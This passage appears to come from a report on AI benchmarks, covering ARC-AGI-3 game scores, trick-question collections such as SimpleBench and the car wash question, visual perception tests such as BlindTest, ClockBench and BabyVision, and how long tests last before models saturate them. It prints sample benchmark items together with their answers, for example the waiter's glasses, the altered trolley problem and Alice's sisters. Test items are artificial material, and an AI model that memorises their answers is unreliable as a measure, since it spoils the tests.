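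Astra also cost far more than the human testers. Its run with the fewest actions cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus.

Astra's notes help explain how it did so well with so few moves. It described each game in compact symbols, which ARC Prize found more precise than similar notes by other models. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three changes in order and identifies each mechanism by its colour number. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, or where the player stood, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything. In the mirror game, a note of this kind might read "blue = mirror of red; wall at column 40; red left 6, then down 3". With this written down, a model can plan the rest of the level without further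 experiments.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to fight guards and predict patrols. Another compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so this run is evidence of what the model and its tools can do together.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive and says it vindicates that view, but he says the key question is how robust the ability is. The games test robustness only narrowly, because their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end.

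### Scores and contests at the end of 2026

Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists six model releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores above 95% by 17 November. It confirms a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra but doesn't label the harness. Faisal gives the Standard scores for the three newest models in the table below and describes the 100% as a Provider Adapter result. The adapter column leaves out scores that developers measured themselves.

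| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The leading models' adapter scores are now too close to rank them, but their Standard scores still differ a lot. Gemini 4 Argon nearly doubled its score with the adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 gained only 16 points, so Fable 5.2 apparently loses less when it has to rely on its own notes.

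The games also still separate the leading models from smaller ones that do well on the puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games. In the same results table, the GPT-6 release scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, exactly the closure line for that test's strictest baseline.

ARC Prize also ran an offline contest on the games in 2026. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. It had also won a small preview contest in summer 2025, with 12.58%. Fields Model, the winner of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, came second in 2026. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The 2026 winning score is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, but the contest used different hidden games, and entrants could build systems specifically for the test.

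The contest offers mixed evidence on whether elaborate harnesses help. Alexis Fox, who had also worked on the Duke harness, and colleagues won the best-paper prize with a method that lets a model use code to search a complete record of the game. But ARC Prize noted that one of the three entries to win an interim prize got its best score with all of its extra machinery turned off. Its author had also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

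ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September ARC Prize had said it was looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such a test may be difficult to keep easy for people, since most of them find inventing something new much harder than learning a small game.

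## Trick questions and altered puzzles since 2024

By 2024 language models had closed or nearly closed most of the older sentence tests, so several researchers wrote short questions in plain English whose obvious answer is wrong. Some are trick questions, which hide an everyday fact behind irrelevant detail. Others are altered puzzles, which change a famous riddle so that the well-known answer no longer fits.

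Here is an invented trick question. A waiter puts eight glasses on a tray and adds three more. He turns the tray upside down to read the label on the bottom, turns it back and adds two glasses. How many glasses are on the tray? A typical wrong answer goes like this:

1. The model picks out the numbers 8, 3 and 2.
2. It treats the story as an addition problem and the label as background.
3. It answers 13.

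The right answer is two, because the first eleven glasses fell off when the waiter turned the tray over.

For an altered puzzle, take the trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one. In the altered version, the five people are already dead. A model that falls back on the original goes wrong as follows:

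1. The trolley, the lever and the numbers five and one all match the famous problem.
2. The model repeats the usual argument that five lives outweigh one.
3. It recommends pulling the lever, which kills the only living person in the story.

### Four collections from 2024

The trolley question comes from *Misguided Attention* (2024), a collection by a developer known as cpldcpu. It contains slightly altered versions of well-known riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments, and a model is supposed to solve each version as written.

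*Alice in Wonderland* (2024), by Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues, tests models on a short family problem. Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister, though it is tempting to repeat the "two" from the question. The paper reports a "dramatic breakdown" on such problems in the best models of the day, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. These models could handle control questions of a similar form, so misreading the numbers or sentences does not explain their failures.

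*Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, also from 2024, combines the two designs. It attributes the models' errors to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it performs poorly on anything outside it. All of these results are from models now more than two years old.

The fourth collection, SimpleBench, is the easiest to follow over time because its makers tested people and kept a leaderboard. It has 213 questions with six options each, according to *SimpleBench*, a description by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The questions cover space and time, social situations and wording designed to mislead. Every model answers the whole set five times, and its score is the average. Models are prompted to think step by step and pick the most realistic answer, so even those without built-in reasoning write out some reasoning.

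In September 2024 the test's page, Simple Bench, said that English speakers could score more than 90%, but the measured human baseline was 83.7%. That baseline comes from nine people, who each answered 25 random questions, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company. That makes 225 answers, so the standard error is about 2.5 points even before allowing for differences between the nine people.

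### When SimpleBench closed

The closure line is 78.7%. These scores come from copies of the leaderboard made in November 2025 and on 8 September 2026:

| System | Leaderboard copy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | November 2025 | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | November 2025 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | November 2025 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) | November 2025 | 62.4% |
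| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 83.6% |
| *Nine people* | | *83.7%* |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

Random guessing would score 16.7%. GPT-4o mini scored clearly below that, so it chose the misleading options more often than it would have by chance. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest of the first 13 models tested, at half the human level.

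In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro was still 2.3 points short of the line on SimpleBench. The test closed within the following ten months, about two years after its release. Claude Fable 5.1 had passed the human baseline itself by 8 September 2026, according to Tabbit, which warns that it could not recheck the original. The closure doesn't depend on that score, because SimpleBench also lists Claude Fable at 81.9%, which is above the line.

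Fable 5.1 is 2.9 points ahead of people, but the standard error of that difference is more than three points, so the lead is too small to count as a clear win. The evidence that the test has closed is stronger. If people really scored 90%, the threshold for counting the test as closed would be 85%, and two models would still be above it.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all told him to walk, although he would need the car there to wash it.

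The question spread quickly, and Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models, tried it on 53 of them. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports how often each was right in ten tries:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Nearly all the wrong answers recommended walking because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Some came close to recognising that the car had to be at the car wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

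Some models could therefore answer the question as soon as it appeared. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the five with a perfect record, came out about three months before the question, so it is very unlikely to have learned the answer from the online discussion. Others took longer. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, put a similar question to the main consumer chatbots on 3 May. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With reasoning turned on, all but GPT-5.4 answered correctly. Horrocks tried each setting only once, so the results for single models are unreliable, but the pattern across four models is unlikely to be luck.

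Smaller models still struggled. In Opper's later poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, wrongly answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive."

### People also fall for trick questions

A common objection is that people get these questions wrong too. Opper had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the car wash question, and only 71.5% said drive. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, about as often as the people surveyed.

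The survey is a poor measure of what people can work out, though. Rapidata shows its questions inside phone apps, as an alternative to watching an advertisement, and people gain nothing by answering correctly. Suppose that everyone who read the question properly said drive and everyone else tapped a button at random. A share *g* of random tappers would then give

share who say drive = 1 − *g* / 2

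To get 71.5%, *g* would have to be 57%. That seems high even for a phone survey, so some people probably read the question and got it wrong. Others may have thought it was about whether such a short drive is worth the trouble.

People do much better when they pay attention. In *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained volunteers judged 100 everyday choices of this kind and picked the option that met the hidden requirement 96% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four of five volunteers agreed. Still, it suggests that most human mistakes on the car wash question come from haste or from reading it differently. These explanations are less convincing for a model that writes a paragraph about fuel efficiency before it answers.

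The objection is stronger against how test makers choose their questions, because nobody searches as hard for questions that people get wrong and models get right.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also answer a trick question correctly for reasons unrelated to the trick. In Opper's first round, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. Over the next ten tries, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time.

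To catch this, Li and colleagues used pairs of questions, much as Levesque had done with pronouns. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, the car isn't needed and walking is the sensible choice. A model that answers "drive" in both cases has not taken the errand into account, but it would get full marks on a test with only the original question.

Their first experiment varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each of seven open models preferred walking to driving, for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop. A model that based its choice on the errand would prefer driving to the car wash equally strongly at every distance, but none of the seven did. Their preference for walking faded similarly with distance for both trips, and the car wash only shifted the whole curve towards driving. Six models recommended walking until the distance reached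 between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away.

The second experiment used the 100 choices that the volunteers had judged. Each has a twin in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. One edit turns a couch into a lamp, which a person can carry. Li and colleagues define selectivity as

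*S* = *p*(present) − *p*(absent)

where each *p* is how often the model picks the option that the requirement calls for, first with the requirement present and then without it. A model that always says drive gets 1 − 1 = 0.

| | Requirement present | Requirement absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
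| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it acted on one that wasn't there almost twice as often as the volunteers did. All ten models tested were more likely to be too cautious than to overlook something. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary trick-question scores overstate models' ability, and the table supports this. Even so, five of the ten models came within five percentage points of the volunteers' 93.3% accuracy across both halves of each pair.

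### What closed the gap

SimpleBench offers some evidence on whether reasoning or model size mattered more. Its leaderboard includes several models with and without built-in reasoning, and two pairs of reasoning models that differ in size:

| Comparison | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 (adds reasoning) | 18.9% | 30.9% |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking (adds reasoning) | 26.3% | 39.6% |
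| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with reasoning | 44.9% | 46.4% |
| o1-mini and o1-preview (larger model) | 18.1% | 41.7% |
| o3-mini and o3 (larger model) | 22.8% | 53.1% |

Reasoning added 12 or 13 points in two cases and almost nothing in the third. The larger reasoning models beat their smaller versions by 24 and 30 points. Long reasoning therefore helped, but a small model that used it was still bad at these questions. The comparison isn't clean, since the models in a pair can differ in other ways, such as training data. Changing the prompt helped less, and one designed for SimpleBench brought only slight improvements.

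Longer reasoning can lead a model away from the right answer. In a test Horrocks ran in April 2026, DeepSeek R1's reasoning correctly stated that the car had to be at the car wash, but then labeled the question a riddle and switched to "walk". By May, R1's reasoning still called the question a riddle but kept the right answer. Horrocks doesn't know whether DeepSeek had trained the model on the question or improved it for unrelated reasons.

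Training on published riddles is the hardest explanation to rule out for famous questions like this one. It is a weaker explanation for SimpleBench, whose makers keep nearly all the questions private, though models can still be trained on similar ones. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by writing new questions.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests based on plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests also included irrelevant numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with it only 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. Models did worse when a request contained more irrelevant numbers.

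These scores are low in large part because of how Wu and colleagues built the test. They had a strong model attempt each request, and if it noticed the trap, they rewrote the request until the trap was harder to notice. They also count a response as a failure if the model points out the problem but carries out the request anyway, which GPT-5.5 did in 21.7% of cases.

The models usually answered correctly when Wu and colleagues asked about the same facts without the misleading task, so they often failed to apply information they had. Adding a short instruction closed much of the gap. Li and colleagues are more sceptical of such fixes. One of their prompts raised GPT-5.4's score on ordinary trick questions by nine points but did not make it better at identifying when a requirement applied. A test in which every request contains a trap cannot detect this lack of improvement, because a model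 that has only become more likely to treat any request as a trap will also score higher.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has 544 easy questions, some with pictures, in families of one new question and three close variations. At least one of five models had to get the first question in each family wrong at least once in four tries, which is a much weaker filter than the one Wu and colleagues used. The results, published on 24 November, also cover newer models, and the top five got between 96% and 98% of single answers right. The models could not have memorised the answers to unpublished questions, so these scores are good evidence that recent progress involves more than learning old riddles.

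The models were less reliable than those scores suggest. When they had to answer every variation of a question correctly on every try, the top five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Each family of questions has four variations, and each model tried each variation four times, so a perfect result required 16 right answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, with mistakes falling at random, would get a perfect result on only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual scores were much higher, so the mistakes must cluster in certain questions. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions that depend on seeing a picture correctly, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text questions.

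## Simple visual perception tests for models that read images

Since 2024, researchers have built tests from simple pictures that people understand at a glance but models often misread. Models must judge which of two points in a photo is closer, whether two circles touch, where a ball will land, or what time a clock shows. The ARC grids mostly avoid the problem of misread images, because models usually receive them as text.

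### How an image reaches the language model

A language model works on tokens, so other software must first turn an image into tokens. Most models do this in four steps:

1. Software cuts the image into small squares called patches. An image of 384 by 384 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 24 × 24, or 576, patches.
2. An image encoder, a separate and usually much smaller network, turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes the patch and its surroundings.
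3. A projection layer converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model receives the converted lists as image tokens, together with the question, and writes an answer.

Fine detail can get lost when a model converts an image into tokens. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, report that GPT-4o's high-resolution setting used 170 tokens for each tile of 512 by 512 pixels, plus 85 tokens for the image. Each of those 170 tokens covers about 1,540 pixels, or a square 39 pixels wide. In some of their test images, two circles, each 55 pixels wide, are less than three pixels apart, so one or two tokens must represent the gap along with everything else in that area.

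Encoders also learn mostly from ordinary photos, in which a three-pixel gap seldom matters. In most models, the encoder processes the image before the language model reads the question, which is called late fusion. A person asked whether two circles touch, by contrast, can look again at the space between them.

### Circles, lines and grids

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues drew their test images by computer. The test, BlindTest, has seven tasks, one of which comes in two versions. They tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

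| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two circles touch or overlap? | 50% | 87% | 91% |
| Which letter of a word is circled? | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| How many nested squares are there? | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| How many times do two lines cross? | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| How many paths join two stations? | 33% | 49% | 58% |
| How many rows and columns are in a grid? | 5% | 47% | 74% |
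| How many overlapping circles are there? | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| How many overlapping pentagons are there? | 20% | 31% | 78% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 77.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a slightly later model, scored 72.8%. The researchers assumed rather than measured a human score of 100%, which puts the closure line at 95%. People might miss a few of the circles that are only just apart. All the models are from 2024, so their scores are poor evidence of whether the test is still open.

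When the researchers moved the overlapping circles apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 66% to 100%. The model evidently understood the question and could count, and it made mistakes only when the shapes were crowded together.

Familiar pictures caused a different kind of mistake. All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but with six circles, accuracy fell to nearly zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a larger group, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the resemblance between five overlapping circles and the Olympic logo. A model that answers based on the logo makes much the same mistake as one that gives the standard answer to an altered trolley problem.

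BLINK, also from 2024, mostly uses photos and has 14 tasks that people can solve at a glance. In the relative depth task, the model has to say which of two marked points in an image is closer to the camera. In other tasks, it matches points between two pictures, works out how the camera moved, or picks the missing piece of a jigsaw. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024), which used BLINK to test a new method, also lists a task of telling real photos from AI-generated ones.

 

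*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that people score 95.7% on BLINK, far above the leading models when BLINK came out. The closure line is 5 points lower, at 90.7%.

In the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, from 2025, a model must predict which of three buckets a ball will land in after it falls onto a series of ramps. Epoch AI's description of the test, *VPCT*, reports that three volunteers each got all 100 problems right, which puts the closure line at 95%.

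A model may give a wrong answer about the ball because it misread the slope of a ramp, or because it saw the ramps correctly but made a mistake about how the ball would roll. The final score doesn't show which mistake the model made.

### Testing the encoder on its own

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found a way to test seeing separately. They took two small open models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and a version of LLaVA-OneVision with half a billion parameters, and left out the language model. For each image, they averaged the encoder's lists of numbers into a single list *x* and trained a simple classifier on it. For two circles, a classifier of this kind calculates

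P(touching) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are all that it learns. The encoder itself stays frozen. If such a simple formula can find the answer, the information must already be in the encoder's output.

The classifiers were right more than 99% of the time, both on whether circles touch and on how often two lines cross. They did equally well on the output of the projection layer, which the language model receives. The complete models did far worse on the same tasks, scoring 33% and 38% on the crossing lines, where guessing gives 33%, and 73% and 84% on the circles.

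This is good evidence that these two models lost the answer after the encoder had captured it. It also weakens the researchers' suggestion that late fusion causes the blindness, at least on these two tasks, because the encoder preserved the gap without access to the question. The largest LLaVA-OneVision model has the same encoder as the smallest but a language model with 72 billion parameters. It was much better at naming the circled letter, which also suggests that the smallest model's errors arose after the encoder.

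The comparison favours the classifiers, though, because each trained on thousands of images of one kind (8,880 for the circles), while the complete models had no such training. The researchers assume that larger commercial encoders also keep enough information, which is plausible but untested here. The result may also not hold for cluttered photos.

Language models may struggle with close shapes in particular because they were trained mostly on clear cases. A classifier trained on nearly touching circles also worked on circles that were far apart, but one trained on widely separated circles did badly on close ones.

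### Clock faces

ClockBench, which Alek Safar released in 2025, has 720 questions about 180 clocks. The clocks come in 36 designs, with Roman or Arabic numerals and different orientations, and Safar made them from scratch to keep them out of models' training data. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports a human score of 89.1%, based on five people. The best of the 11 models tested at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%.

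Later scores are higher. A copy of the leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page lists Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL first, at 39.4%, compared with 90.7% for people. It also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.9%, more than five points above its launch score, so results from different dates may not be strictly comparable.

By spring 2026, the best model read analogue clocks correctly about half the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the top score as 50.1%. Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, reports 50.6% for the best model, GPT-5.4, and 90.1% for people. By either figure, the best model was about 35 points below the closure line in April 2026, so the test was still open. Stronger models have come out since.

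Claude Opus 4.6 came last on ClockBench, according to Agarwal, although it had scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 a few months earlier. Evidently, a model can be good at working out abstract rules and still struggle to read a clock.

Part of the difficulty is the short hour hand. In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, the blogger synthsentience tested Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models on pointers and scales. The models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels, but their accuracy collapsed when it stopped short of them. To read a short hour hand, a model has to extend the hand's line to the numbers, and a small error in the angle can give the wrong hour.

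### BabyVision: from 50% to 90% in six months

BabyVision, released in January 2026, has 388 questions of 22 kinds, which Chen and colleagues based on children's textbooks and standard tests of visual development. In one question, tangled lines run from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to say which item goes into which bin. Gemini 3 Pro followed the newspaper's line correctly but switched lines at a crossing, so it swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

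Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered every question and averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score of any model at release, 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The results varied a great deal from task to task:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines observation | 100% | 83% | 56% |
| Logic patterns | 100% | 68% | 68% |
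| Views of a 3D object | 94% | 67% | 50% |
| Mazes | 95% | 30% | 15% |
| Counting 3D blocks | 100% | 20% | 16% |
| Finding two identical figures | 80% | 15% | 9% |
| Connecting items along tangled lines | 90% | 13% | 32% |

Gemini 3 Pro did well on one line-tracing task and very badly on another, so an overall score is a poor measure of any single skill. Chen and colleagues think models do better when they can put a rule into words, such as "each shape turns a quarter to the right". A wavy outline or the path of one line among many is much harder to describe. Some tasks have only a few questions, so small differences between models are unreliable.

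Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children from one school, 20 in each of four age groups. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. With only 20 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 11 points, so these age comparisons are rough at best.

The test closed six months after its release. When it launched its K3 model in July, Kimi (2026) published BabyVision scores for five models that could write and run Python code:

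| Model | BabyVision score with Python |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% |

Claude Fable 5 passed the 89.1% closure line by 1.4 points, slightly less than one standard error, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed it by 0.2 points. The closure date is therefore approximate, and it applies only to models with tools. The models tested at release did not have Python, so the rise from 49.7% to 90.5% reflects both better models and the use of tools.

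### Why some scores jumped and others didn't

Larger images alone do not seem to explain the progress. The models tested on BlindTest did about equally well at three image sizes on most tasks. Encoders have also stayed small. Kimi lists K3's encoder at 401 million parameters, in a model with 2.8 trillion. The LLaVA-OneVision models of 2024 already had encoders of about that size, so the size of K3's encoder can't explain the progress, though it may be better trained.

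Training on synthetic images is a more promising explanation for sudden gains. A program that draws a clock or two circles can also output the right answer, so a developer can make any number of practice questions. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* describes software that does this for gauges and varies the pointers, scales, fonts, lighting and clutter. The experiment with the classifiers shows how quickly a system can learn a narrow task from such images, provided they include the hard cases. Such training could improve a model a lot on one test and little on others, which would fit the uneven scores. It is not publicly known how much the leading developers have relied on synthetic images.

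Longer reasoning has had mixed results. On BlindTest, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 71.6%, about a point below the ordinary version, and Alibaba's QVQ scored almost 12 points below the model it was based on. On BabyVision, reasoning raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's score from 19.5% to 22.2%. But on the ClockBench leaderboard, the reasoning version of that model scored 14.4%, compared with 39.4% for the version without built-in reasoning. GPT-5 scored 11.1% there at high reasoning effort, while its chat version scored 32.8%.

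These results make sense if the first reading of the image is the weak step. *BLINK-Twice* (2025), a harder test in the style of BLINK, found that written reasoning helps somewhat but still depends on what the model first perceived. If a model misreads the hour hand, it can reason at length and still give the wrong hour. An initial misreading doesn't explain why reasoning would make the score so much worse, though, and the versions may differ in other ways.

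Models also did poorly when they could draw their answers. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 BabyVision questions for models that generate images, which could trace a route or circle a difference on the picture. The best of the three models tested, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 18.3%, and none of them solved any of the mazes.

Tools such as Python let a model go back to the image. It can crop the area around two circles and enlarge it, so that the encoder processes a gap of thirty pixels instead of three. It can also bypass the encoder by having a program follow a line pixel by pixel. In Kimi's results, Python raised Claude Fable 5's score on ZeroBench, a set of very hard picture questions, from 23% to 46% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 17% to 35%, counting a question as solved if any of five attempts was right. On MMMU-Pro, which asks college-level questions about pictures, Python added only five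 points for Fable 5 and less than two for Sol.

Kimi doesn't give BabyVision scores without Python, so it's unclear how much of the gain there came from the tools. But on PerceptionBench, Kimi's own test of basic visual skills, the best of the five models scored only 59.7%. That test has no published human score, but the result suggests that the models still had trouble with basic perception in the same month that one of them closed BabyVision.

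## How long each test lasted, and whether successors lasted longer

AI has closed thirteen of the fourteen tests in this table. Those thirteen lasted from two months to more than eight years. A dash means no known score gives a date.

| Test | Released | Human baseline | Best score at release | First closed by any system | Months | First closed by a general model | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
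| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 92% | Little above 50% | November 2019 | About 100 | May 2020 | About 106 |
| COPA | 2011 | 99% | 65.4% | October 2019 | About 100 | — | — |
| SWAG | August 2018 | 88% | 59.2% | October 2018 | 2 | — | — |
| CommonsenseQA | November 2018 | 88.9% | 55.9% | December 2021 | 37 | By May 2023 | 54 or fewer |
| Social IQa | April 2019 | 84.4% | 64.5% | By March 2021 | 23 or fewer | — | — |
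| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 95.6% | 47.3% | March 2021 | 22 | March 2023 | 46 |
| WinoGrande | July 2019 | 94.0% | 79.1% | May 2020 | 10 | About 2024 | 54–65 |
| PIQA | November 2019 | 94.9% | 77.1% | March 2021 | 16 | — | — |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 60.2% | About 20% (2020) | December 2024 | 61 | Unclear | — |
| SimpleBench | By September 2024 | 83.7% | 41.7% | November 2025 to September 2026 | 14–24 | Same | 14–24 |
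| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 66% | 4% | Early 2026 | About 11 | Unclear | — |
| ClockBench | 2025 | 89.1% | 13.3% | Open in April 2026 | — | Open in April 2026 | — |
| BabyVision | January 2026 | 94.1% | 49.7% | July 2026 | 6 | Same | 6 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 100% | 0.5% | September 2026 | 5 | Unclear | — |

The BabyVision date is for models that could run Python, and the ARC-AGI-3 date is for the Provider Adapter, the harness that keeps a model's reasoning between moves. The ARC tests have no clear dates for general models because developers trained, or may have trained, on the public puzzles and games.

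The AI score at release is a poor predictor of how long a test will last. Scores on WinoGrande and PIQA started within two points of each other, but WinoGrande lasted 10 months and PIQA lasted 16. ARC-AGI-3 closed faster than either, even though its starting score was 0.5%.

General models used to trail fine-tuned ones, closing the Winograd set six months later, HellaSwag two years later and WinoGrande about four years later. But general models were the first to close SimpleBench and BabyVision.

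### Whether successors lasted longer

HellaSwag lasted eleven times as long as SWAG, but the other successors had shorter lives than the tests they followed. A second comparison is more favourable to them. It asks how long after the older test the successor closed:

| Older test and successor | Older test lasted | Successor lasted | Successor closed later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG and HellaSwag | 2 months | 22 months | 29 months |
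| Winograd and WinoGrande | About 100 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | 61 months | About 11 months | About 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | About 11 months | 5 months | About 7 months |

WinoGrande lasted a tenth as long as the original, as the second and third columns show, but it lasted longer if both are counted from its release in July 2019. From that date, Levesque's 2011 sentences lasted four months and WinoGrande lasted ten. The six-month difference is a cautious figure, because UnifiedQA only just crossed WinoGrande's line and the first clear pass came ten months later.

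All four successors therefore stayed open longer than their predecessors, by between half a year and two and a half years. The last column shows no steady trend, and four pairs are too few to establish one.

### Why the intervals mislead

Tests of very different ages tend to close together when a new kind of model arrives, so the interval between a test's release and its closing depends largely on how long before that model the test came out. In autumn 2019, T5 and RoBERTa closed COPA and the Winograd set, both from 2011. In March 2021, UNICORN closed HellaSwag and PIQA with a single training method, so their intervals differ by six months only because their release dates do. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the line set by the 66% baseline on ARC-AGI-2 and the stricter of the two lines on ARC-AGI-1, a test more than five years older.

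A test's lifetime also includes time when it could not register progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and a terrible one can both score 0%. They also find that most tests saturate too quickly to reveal long-run trends, and they use a statistical method to combine many tests into one scale. A test is informative only between its floor and its ceiling, and AI systems have often crossed that range quickly. Most of the rise on the Winograd set came over 17 months, though the test lasted more than eight years. On ARC-AGI-3, the best official score rose from 7.8% to 99.9% in two months, helped by the change of harness. These two tests differ much less in how long scores took to climb than in how long the tests lasted.

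Recent tests look short-lived partly because little time has passed since their release. By December 2026, a test released that January could have a recorded lifetime of at most 11 months. BabyVision and ARC-AGI-3 have closed, but slower tests from the same year are still open and have no recorded lifetime. Averaging only the closed tests would therefore make recent lifetimes look shorter than they are.

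Effort has also grown. ARC's prize money grew more than fiftyfold between 2020 and 2024, and the best private score rose more during the 2024 contest than in the four years before it. ARC Prize (2024) counted 17,789 entries that year and knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to the puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) reports that by the end of 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published ARC scores in the documents that accompany their new models. Faisal reports that the two 2026 contests drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries. The only Winograd contest drew at most six systems.

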